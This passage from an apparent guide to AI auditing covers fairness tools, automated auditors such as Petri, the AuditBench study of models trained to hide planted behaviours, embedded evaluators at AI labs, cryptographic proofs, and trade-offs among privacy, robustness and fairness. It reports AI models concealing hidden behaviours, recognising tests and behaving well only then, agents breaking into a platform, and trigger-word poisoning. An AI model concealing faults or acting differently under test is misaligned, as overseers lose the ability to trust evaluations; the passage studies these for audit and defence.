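Three free Python packages do most of this arithmetic. Each takes a table listing the model's decision for each person, the person's group and, for some measures, the true outcome.

- *Fairlearn*, which began at Microsoft, breaks down almost any measure by group or by combination of groups. It also has methods for reducing the gaps.
- *AI Fairness 360*, from IBM, has dozens of fairness measures and a larger collection of methods for reducing bias before, during or after training.
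- *Aequitas*, from the University of Chicago, was designed mainly for audits. It compares each group with a reference group and marks differences larger than a tolerance the user sets.

Reweighing, a method in AI Fairness 360, changes how much each training example counts. If past recruiters hired 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, equal hiring rates with the same total would have meant 175 of each. So each hired man gets a weight of 175/200, or about 0.88, and each hired woman 175/150, or about 1.17. The model then trains on data in which sex and hiring are unrelated. Other methods set a different cut-off for each group after training. They are easy to apply, but US law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex, so using a feature in a package may be illegal for a given task.

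Users also have to check how a package calculates its ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, 64.2% of Hispanic applicants score above the median, compared with 50% of black applicants and 37.5% of white applicants. The city's rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which gives black applicants a ratio of 0.78. AI Fairness 360 divides by the rate of a privileged group that the user names. If the user names white applicants, the same data give black applicants a ratio of 1.33, which suggests an advantage instead of a disadvantage.

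None of these packages can determine the right measure, supply missing data about race, or establish who was qualified. They also analyse only the people in the table, so they will not detect that a job advertisement put some people off applying.

### Where auditors lack tools

Bias packages cover a small part of an auditor's work. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted 390 tools, including both software and documents such as checklists, by the stage of an audit they serve. A later version of the survey has 435 tools.

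| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance, including fairness | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocacy, meaning pressing for change | 13 |
| Giving auditors controlled access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The standards stage has the most tools, but of its 184, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents and only 8% include any code or data. Practitioners found many of these tools too vague to use. In an earlier survey that Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62% of 152 practitioners used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

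The interviews support the main finding, although a low count alone doesn't prove a shortage, since an auditor can communicate results with a word processor. Auditors often built their own software to collect data from websites, and one journalist complained that these programs "break all the time". Several auditors said they needed better ways to involve the people a system affects, who may notice harms that the auditor would not think to measure. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language, so they can miss how a model behaves in others.

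The search for tools covered mostly English-language sources and ended in September 2023, before most of the current software for auditing general-purpose language models existed.

### Automated auditors for general models

A chatbot doesn't select applicants, so there is no selection rate to compute. Its faults may appear only in certain conversations, and there are far too many possible conversations for people to try. Developers increasingly have one language model test another. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, *Petri*, in October 2025. An audit with Petri works like this:

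1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. It might ask whether the model will help a manager hide a safety problem.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a detailed scene. It writes the background instructions, plays the user and can invent tools for the target model to use.
3. The target model responds. The auditor model makes up the results of any tools the target uses and adapts its next message. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else.
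4. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it for several kinds of worrying behaviour.
5. People read the conversations with the highest scores.

This lets a small team examine hundreds of situations in a day. But the audit covers only the kinds of situation in the seeds, and if it finds no problems, the result doesn't show whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something.

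### AuditBench

One way to measure what an auditor misses is to give it models with known faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first, many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used adversarial training to make them conceal it. They collected prompts that produced disclosures and trained the models to give unrevealing answers to those prompts. In a stronger version, they also used the disclosures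 as examples of what not to say. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting and two levels of concealment produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each target model with each set of tools.

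| What the agent had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three special ways of prompting are to supply the first words of the target's reply, to have the target write the user's next message, and to give it plain text to continue outside the chat format. The second exposed the model that flattered Anthropic staff. When it wrote the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue. With a helper model writing the prompts, the agent found the flattery in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker concealment.

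Petri got its low score in its first version, which the researchers ran with 106 standard seeds, most of them about high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Its summaries did help with some behaviours. The agent caught a model that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them. But it caught a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many of them pursued ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the real fault. A company using Petri should write seeds for its own product and still run other tests.

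How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tool. The best tool, text continuation with a helper model, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but only about 31% of the time on those trained on conversations, as inferred from its overall average of 58.0%. On the hardest group, trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped on the easiest models but made results slightly worse, on average, on those with stronger concealment. A tool that works on one type of planted fault may therefore fail on another.

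Success rates in real audits may be lower or higher than these. As with the sleeper agents, planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, and ten guesses is generous. But a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

The résumé company can use the same method in its own bias audit. It could train a copy of the screener on data in which every applicant with a long career gap was rejected, then give that copy to its auditor without saying what is wrong with it. If the auditor doesn't find the problem, a clean report on the real screener is weak evidence that the screener is unbiased.

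## Judging whether an audit can be relied on

Suppose the résumé company offers its screener to a large retailer, along with an audit report showing an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. The retailer would learn little from even a correctly calculated ratio if the company had picked which jobs to include, or had retrained the model since the audit.

### What to find out about an audit

An audit's reliability depends partly on who chose its scope. An auditor who saw only applications for warehouse jobs could not have found a gap among applicants for office jobs. A good report lists what the auditor asked to examine and what the company refused to show.

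An audit's scope includes the standard it applies. New York's hiring audits have an official formula, but audits of *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose systems) have nothing comparable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing these systems is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can still check facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a verdict that the system is safe is closer to an expert opinion.

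**Who paid?** Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also want standard contracts, so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An unpaid auditor may still depend on the company's goodwill for access.

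**Who could edit the review?** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report in the autumn of 2026. The reviews differed considerably in what the reviewers could see and what Anthropic could remove, which a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report would miss. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came sixteen days later, the reviewers saw extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but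 thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

**Is the audited model the one in use?** If the retailer downloads the screener, it can compute a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and compare it with one in the audit report. If the résumé company runs the model on its own servers, the retailer can resubmit some of the auditor's test cases and check whether the scores match. Documents under review can also change. METR (2026) published two versions of one review in May because Anthropic was revising the report it covered.

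### What each level of access can establish

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. The table uses their levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (*black box*) | That a fault exists, and how often it appears in the cases tried | Whether other inputs would trigger it, and why it happens |
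| Some internal information, such as the probability of each token (*grey box*) | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of what the model has learned but does not show |
| Parameters, internal activity and permission to fine-tune (*white box*) | How the model holds up against gradient attacks, and whether retraining brings back knowledge that seemed to be gone | Where a behaviour came from, and whether customers get this model |
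| Training data, code and company records (*outside the box*) | What the model learned from, which tests the company ran, and who approved the release | Whether the records are complete and honest |

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can do much of a bias audit by querying the model, because the audit measures the model's decisions. To test adversarial training properly, the auditor usually needs the parameters, because the strongest image attacks use the model's gradients, which are computed from them. To verify a differential privacy claim, the auditor needs the training code and logs, because attacks on the finished model can only disprove the claim.

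Companies often refuse to give auditors deeper access to a model because someone might steal its parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the model through a controlled interface that prevents copying. Auditors could also work in the company's offices.

More access does not always produce a better report. Yoo also gave the small language model that wrote policy reports genuine evidence from inside another model. With this evidence alone, it cited 10.1 pieces of evidence per report, up from 3.9 when it had only summaries and extracts of the policy text. But reviewers' scores for how well the text supported its claims fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5. When it had both kinds of evidence, the score recovered to 4.50 and the reports were slightly more useful than with the text alone, though it still misused the internal evidence more. A skilled human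 auditor would probably do better, but a long list of internal evidence is not enough reason to rely on an audit.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit of a frontier developer took on trust.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best practice of 2025; the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
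| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Direct checks of more of what lower levels assume | The company's systems and processes, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to exclude deception | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

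The evidence for a higher level might include model internals, records of the company's computing use, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Deception makes the top levels hard to reach. An auditor can find a mistake in a training log by reading it carefully, but a forged log may look perfect. The auditor would therefore need evidence the company could not fake, perhaps measurements taken from the chips.

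When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators fell far short of AAL-1. They had the same access as any customer, and developers sometimes did not name them. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company. Apollo Research, a safety lab, uses recent incidents to argue for such evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Apollo argues that checks on the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

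Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information. METR may disclose that it has made redactions, and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

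Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The objection about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR disclosed them and has since published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic.

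Money seems to be less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, raises more questions. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially, yet in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) it says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges there that independent evaluation has no settled funding model. Readers of an Accenture report should look for an account of who paid whom.

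### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

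| Assessor | Scope | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
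| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and correct training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes |

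NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

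Two of the restrictions could matter a good deal. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but those results will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, and not to the public.

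Goodfire is closer to a contractor, as Mowshowitz observes. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a project designed mainly to help the developer is not an audit.

### A finding that readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's people worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though it addressed a single question.

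Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss worse, because another expert might have read the evidence differently.

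Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but did not justify keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

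Redaction sometimes does less damage than this. METR stated that the four developers covered by its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers should look for a statement like this, and for the auditor's opinion of the reasons given for any redactions. If an auditor may not disclose that something is missing, a report that looks complete proves very little.

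### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can sometimes let an auditor verify a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. The résumé company could prove its impact ratio like this:

1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a hash of the model's parameters combined with a random number. Nobody can work out the parameters from it, and the company can't swap the model later without being caught.
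2. The auditor supplies a set of test applications.
3. The company runs the model on them and returns the results with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a piece of data that shows the committed model really produced those results, without revealing anything else about the parameters.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which usually takes much less computing than making it, and calculates the ratio.

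Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the idea to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their system, a developer also commits to its dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. An outsider could then learn whether a certain copyrighted work was in the data without seeing the rest. The system hides the data and the parameters but not the model's design. The researchers demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, all far smaller than a leading language model.

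Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues did something similar for differential privacy in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024). Their proof covers the random sampling and the added noise, so a developer who left out the noise could not produce a valid one. That makes the proof stronger evidence than an attack on the model can give. Proving a guarantee of ε = 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 classifier took about 100 hours.

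Special hardware requires less computation. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of exactly which program ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to break into several of these protected areas.

Even a perfect proof leaves important things unproved:

- That the data are real. If the company chose the test applications itself, it could invent 2,000 applicants whom the model treats equally. The proof would be valid and the audit worthless.
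- That the company uses the committed model on real applicants. It would need to supply a proof with each decision, or let someone check decisions at random.
- That the steps outside the proof work. A proof about the model does not cover the PDF conversion or a recruiter who ignores the scores.
- That the standard is the right one. Cryptography can't settle which fairness measure the company should meet.

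### Systems that behave differently when tested

A system may act differently when someone tests it, and a dishonest company can be the cause. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. A company could likewise send an auditor's queries to a better-behaved model. An AI model may also detect a test without anyone having planned it, as Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to have done.

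Either possibility makes a clean result less informative, though a bad result is as informative as before. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that the tests would expose such a fault 90% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault to about 1%. But if a faulty model would recognise the tests 80% of the time and then behave well throughout, the tests would expose the fault only 18% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%. Running more tests of the same kind will not help much if the model recognises them all by the same signs.

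Auditors can get around part of this by studying behaviour outside tests. Apollo Research plans to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models, which requires access that no outside customer has. For the résumé screener, the auditor can more simply recalculate the impact ratio from a random sample of last month's real applications and the scores the recruiters saw.

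## Using the three tools on one model

A developer may want one model that resists attacks, protects the people in its training data and treats groups alike. Applying the three tools in turn may not produce such a model, because adversarial training and differential privacy change the same parameters, so a gain on one test can cause a loss on another. Chandrasekaran and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers mostly studied such protections in isolation. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed the side effects in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), and suggest that most of them come from how closely a model fits its training data and how much it memorises single records.

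### Adversarial training can reveal who was in the data

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer anywhere within r of each training example. This stability carries over only partly to new examples, and an attacker can use the difference to guess which examples the model was trained on. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, examined Mądry's CIFAR-10 classifier, which got 96% of altered training images right but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker could alter an image and guess that it was in the training data if the model still classifies it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. With equal numbers of training and test images, the guess is right about 75% of the time (half of 96% plus half of 53%).

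Their real attack, which used the model's confidence, did about as well. It was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the best attack on an ordinary classifier and 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy also rose with r, from 66.5% at r = 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255. But the attacks were barely better than chance on a set of provably robust models that fitted their training data poorly.

Newer models probably leak less. The strong classifier described earlier has 93.4% robust accuracy on training images and 73.9% on test images, so the simple guess above would be right about 60% of the time.

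An average can hide much worse results for some records, as Song and Mittal (2020) warn in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. On Mądry's classifier, a version of the attack was right 90% of the time for cats and 64% for cars. An average may also look reassuring because the attack was weak. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes an attack that probes a model's internal activity. Existing tests ranked a training image above a new one only 53% to 62% of the time, close to chance. Probing raised this to between 81% and 88%.

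The recent paper *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* revises the explanation for a different attack, in which someone with the model's parameters tries to reconstruct the faces in its training data. It reports that a model which had memorised its whole dataset under random labels resisted this attack. The attack's success depended on whether the model relied on features a person could see, as robust models tend to. Training a model to avoid such features cut successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%, but made the model easier to fool.

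Adversarial training makes little difference to some leaks. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested whether an attacker could infer people's race or sex from a model trained on census data. Adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy by about two percentage points, which they consider negligible.

### Combining adversarial training with differential privacy

DP-SGD can limit the membership leak because its guarantee holds for any loss. But the developer has to treat an example and its attacked copies as one unit. If the résumé company added one attacked copy of each application as a separate example, at the same sampling rate and noise, the ε for an application would double from 1.4 to 2.8. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes a method that avoids this by averaging the gradients of all the copies before clipping.

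Adversarial training needs a larger network, while differentially private training works best with few parameters, so the two methods still conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite work by Hayes and colleagues in which combining them made models do worse on new data.

Private training alone may also make a model easier to fool, because it tends to leave examples closer to the boundary between categories. The evidence is mixed, and some settings seem to produce robust models. Private training can also mask gradients, so the developer's robustness tests should include an attack that doesn't use them.

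Differential privacy does help against a few poisoned records. Waheed and colleagues planted a trigger word in the training data of a three-billion-parameter language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time after ordinary training and 2.0% after private training with ε = 1. Even with private training, it worked about half the time with 673 poisoned records and almost always with 3,367, because differential privacy limits the influence of each record, and the model can still learn a pattern that many records share. Private training also reduced accuracy from about 96% to between 88% and 90%.

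About 1% of the résumé company's old applications contain hidden text, and this protection had fallen by half at roughly that share. The company should therefore run its PDF conversion on the old applications too.

### Differential privacy costs small groups more accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights to 500, compared with about 6,000 of each of the other digits.

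| Training | Accuracy on eights | Accuracy on twos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | – |
| Noise only | 93% | – |
| Both (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

The training step explains the gap. A model makes larger errors on examples it has rarely seen, so their gradients are larger. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a norm of 12 for eights and below 3 for the common digits. Clipping to C = 1 shortens a gradient of norm 3 to a third of its length and a gradient of norm 12 to a twelfth.

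The noise then hides more of what clipping leaves. A batch of 256 contained two or three eights and about 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the eights' gradients could add up to at most 3, and those of a common digit to about 28. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. Without clipping, the eights' gradients were probably large enough to overcome it. In the résumé company's run, a group that makes up 1% of applicants supplies about ten applications per batch. Their gradients can add up to at most 10, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4.

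Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only cause, since reptiles, a small class of animals, lost little accuracy. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but raised ε, and longer training did not narrow the gap. These experiments are old and used small models, but VaultGemma's heavy losses on rare facts fit the same explanation.

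The usual remedy, giving the small group more weight, doesn't combine easily with DP-SGD. Suppose the company gives each hired woman a weight of 1.17, as in the reweighing example. If it applies the weight before clipping, any gradient already longer than C is still cut to C, so the weight doesn't make it any longer. If it applies the weight after clipping, one application can contribute up to 1.17C, so the company must add 17% more noise to the summed gradient to keep the same privacy guarantee. Calculating the weights from applicants' data also uses some of the privacy budget.

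### Adversarial training protects some classes better than others

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each kind of picture, so group size cannot explain the results in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the paper's error rates at r = 8/255.

| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
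|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a version with invented numbers, a model sorts applications by a single score. Unqualified applicants average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and qualified ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, because there are many ways to be qualified. The cut-off with the fewest errors overall is about −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of unqualified applicants and 12% of qualified ones.

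If an attacker can move any score by 1 towards the wrong side, the best cut-off is about 0.24. Without an attack, this cut-off misclassifies 1% of the unqualified and 19% of the qualified. Protecting against the attacker moves the cut-off towards the qualified, whose scores vary more, so more of them are misclassified.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps across many datasets and designs, and adds that giving weak classes more weight lowered overall accuracy or robustness. In *GF-Score* (2026), Shah, Visavadiya and Padala scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models by how much an attacker provably must change an image to fool them. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. They conclude that more robust models tend to have a wider gap between their strongest and weakest classes.

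Their figures can also be read more favorably. The five models with the highest overall scores protected their weakest class far better than the five with the lowest. They also had less inequality relative to the average, with Gini coefficients of 0.11 to 0.14 compared with 0.19 to 0.33. A stronger model may have a larger gap in protection between cars and cats and still protect cats better than a weak model does.

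These are classes that a model sorts things into, not groups of people. Applicants with unusual careers might well fare as the cat class did, but the company would have to measure whether they do.

### Bias audits and privacy

*Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) turns a White House statement of principles into advice for developers. It advises them not to collect excessive data, but also to test for discrimination by race, sex, religion and disability. A company can't run those tests without sensitive data it might otherwise never hold. The law sets conditions on using such data, and the differential privacy guarantee from training doesn't cover the file that contains it.

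Publishing the results can also expose people. New York's rule requires figures that include each group's selection rate. If a group has one member and a selection rate of zero, anyone who can identify that person learns that the tool rejected them.

Noise would hide this but make the figures for small groups unreliable. If an auditor added noise to each published count with ε = 0.5, a count would move by three or more about 22% of the time. For 200 successful men out of 1,000, adding three changes the selection rate from 20% to 20.3%. In the city's worked example, seven of 17 Native American women were successful. A shift of three would change their impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.45 or 1.13, even if every other number stayed exact. The auditor should see the exact counts in confidence and add noise, where the law allows it, only to the public version.

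The noise added in differentially private training also affects audits. Two runs with identical settings produce different models, and the differences are likely to be largest for small groups, so the auditor must test the model the company will use.

An audit does not change the model, but retraining it to correct a bias does. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite studies in which training for equal treatment made membership inference easier, because the model memorised some records from the minority group. The training also left examples closer to the decision boundary, so an attacker could cause an error with a smaller change to the input.

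| Measure | Improves | Tends to worsen | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resistance to the attacks it covers | Ordinary accuracy, membership privacy, equality between easy and hard classes | Bias in past decisions |
| Differential privacy | Privacy of each unit, resistance to a few poisoned records | Accuracy, especially for small groups; sometimes resistance to altered inputs | Patterns that many records share, including bias |
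| Bias audit | Knowledge of unequal treatment | Privacy, through the extra data it needs | The model |
| Retraining to correct a bias | The chosen fairness measure | Membership privacy, robustness, often accuracy | Attacks and leaks that it did not address |

### An order of work for the résumé screener

One rule of thumb is that two protections are compatible if they act at different stages, such as on the data and during training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested this on 30 combinations and found a balanced accuracy of 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Asking whether a later protection undoes an earlier one, or removes something it relies on, reached 86%. For the résumé company, this suggests the following order:

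1. Prepare the data. Keep each person's latest application, delete unnecessary details and run the PDF conversion. Store sex and race in a separate file and set aside applications for testing. Audit the recruiters' past decisions now, because any weights will affect the noise.
2. Rehearse on public or invented résumés. Choose the attacks, batch size and clipping norm there. Train an ordinary version, one with each method alone, and one with both.
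3. Train once on the real applications, with every chosen method in the same run. A later round of ordinary adversarial training on those applications would break the privacy guarantee.
4. Choose one cut-off score, then audit the whole system. The cut-off affects the impact ratio and also which hidden commands succeed.
5. If the audit finds a fault, correct the cause and start again from the downloaded model. A second private run on the same applications can bring the total ε to 2.8 by simple addition, so the company should reserve some of its budget for this.

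After each training run, and after any change to the cut-off or the PDF conversion, the company should repeat four tests:

- Accuracy, error rates and impact ratio for each group, with margins of error.
- Attack success rate, overall and for each group.
- Membership inference with both clean and altered résumés, reporting the most exposed records as well as the average.
- The accuracy each group loses to privacy. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula: the ordinary model's accuracy on the group minus the average accuracy of private models on it. The rehearsal in step 2 is the place to measure this.

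Waheed and colleagues developed AMULET, free software for running many of these tests together. None of the 11 earlier packages they reviewed could test how a protection against one risk affects other risks.

The rehearsal might produce the results below. All the figures are invented.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all applicants | 85% | 83% | 81% | 77% |
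| Accuracy, applicants with foreign qualifications | 82% | 78% | 75% | 66% |
| Hidden commands that succeed | 30% | 3% | 34% | 7% |
| Correct membership guesses | 58% | 66% | 51% | 51% |

Suppose the company accepts an attack success rate of up to 5% and a gap of up to six points between the two accuracy figures. Adversarial training alone meets both limits, and private training alone meets the limit on the gap. A model trained with both methods exceeds both limits, with a gap of 11 points and an attack success rate of 7%.

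The company also needs enough test applications to detect such a gap. If 500 of them come from people with foreign qualifications, an accuracy of 78% for that group has a margin of error of about four points. With 50, the margin is more than 11 points, and the company could easily miss the problem.

Given results like these, the company should probably keep the private training and drop or reduce the adversarial training. The PDF conversion already removes most hidden text, but no later patch can replace differential privacy.

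## How laws require these tools

A law can require a developer to use a particular method, to measure and report something, to achieve a result, or only to publish a plan. A duty to train with differential privacy would require a method, a duty to publish an impact ratio requires a measurement, and a ban on tools with a ratio below 0.8 would require a result. None of the laws below requires adversarial training or differential privacy. Several describe a result in general terms and leave the developer to decide how to achieve it and how much is enough.

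### The résumé screener under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, puts its heaviest product duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the résumé screener would be high-risk if the company used it to hire people in the EU. Because the company built the screener and uses it under its own name, it is the *provider*, the party with most of the duties. (Fine-tuning a downloaded model doesn't normally give it the duties of a general-purpose model's developer as well. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original.)

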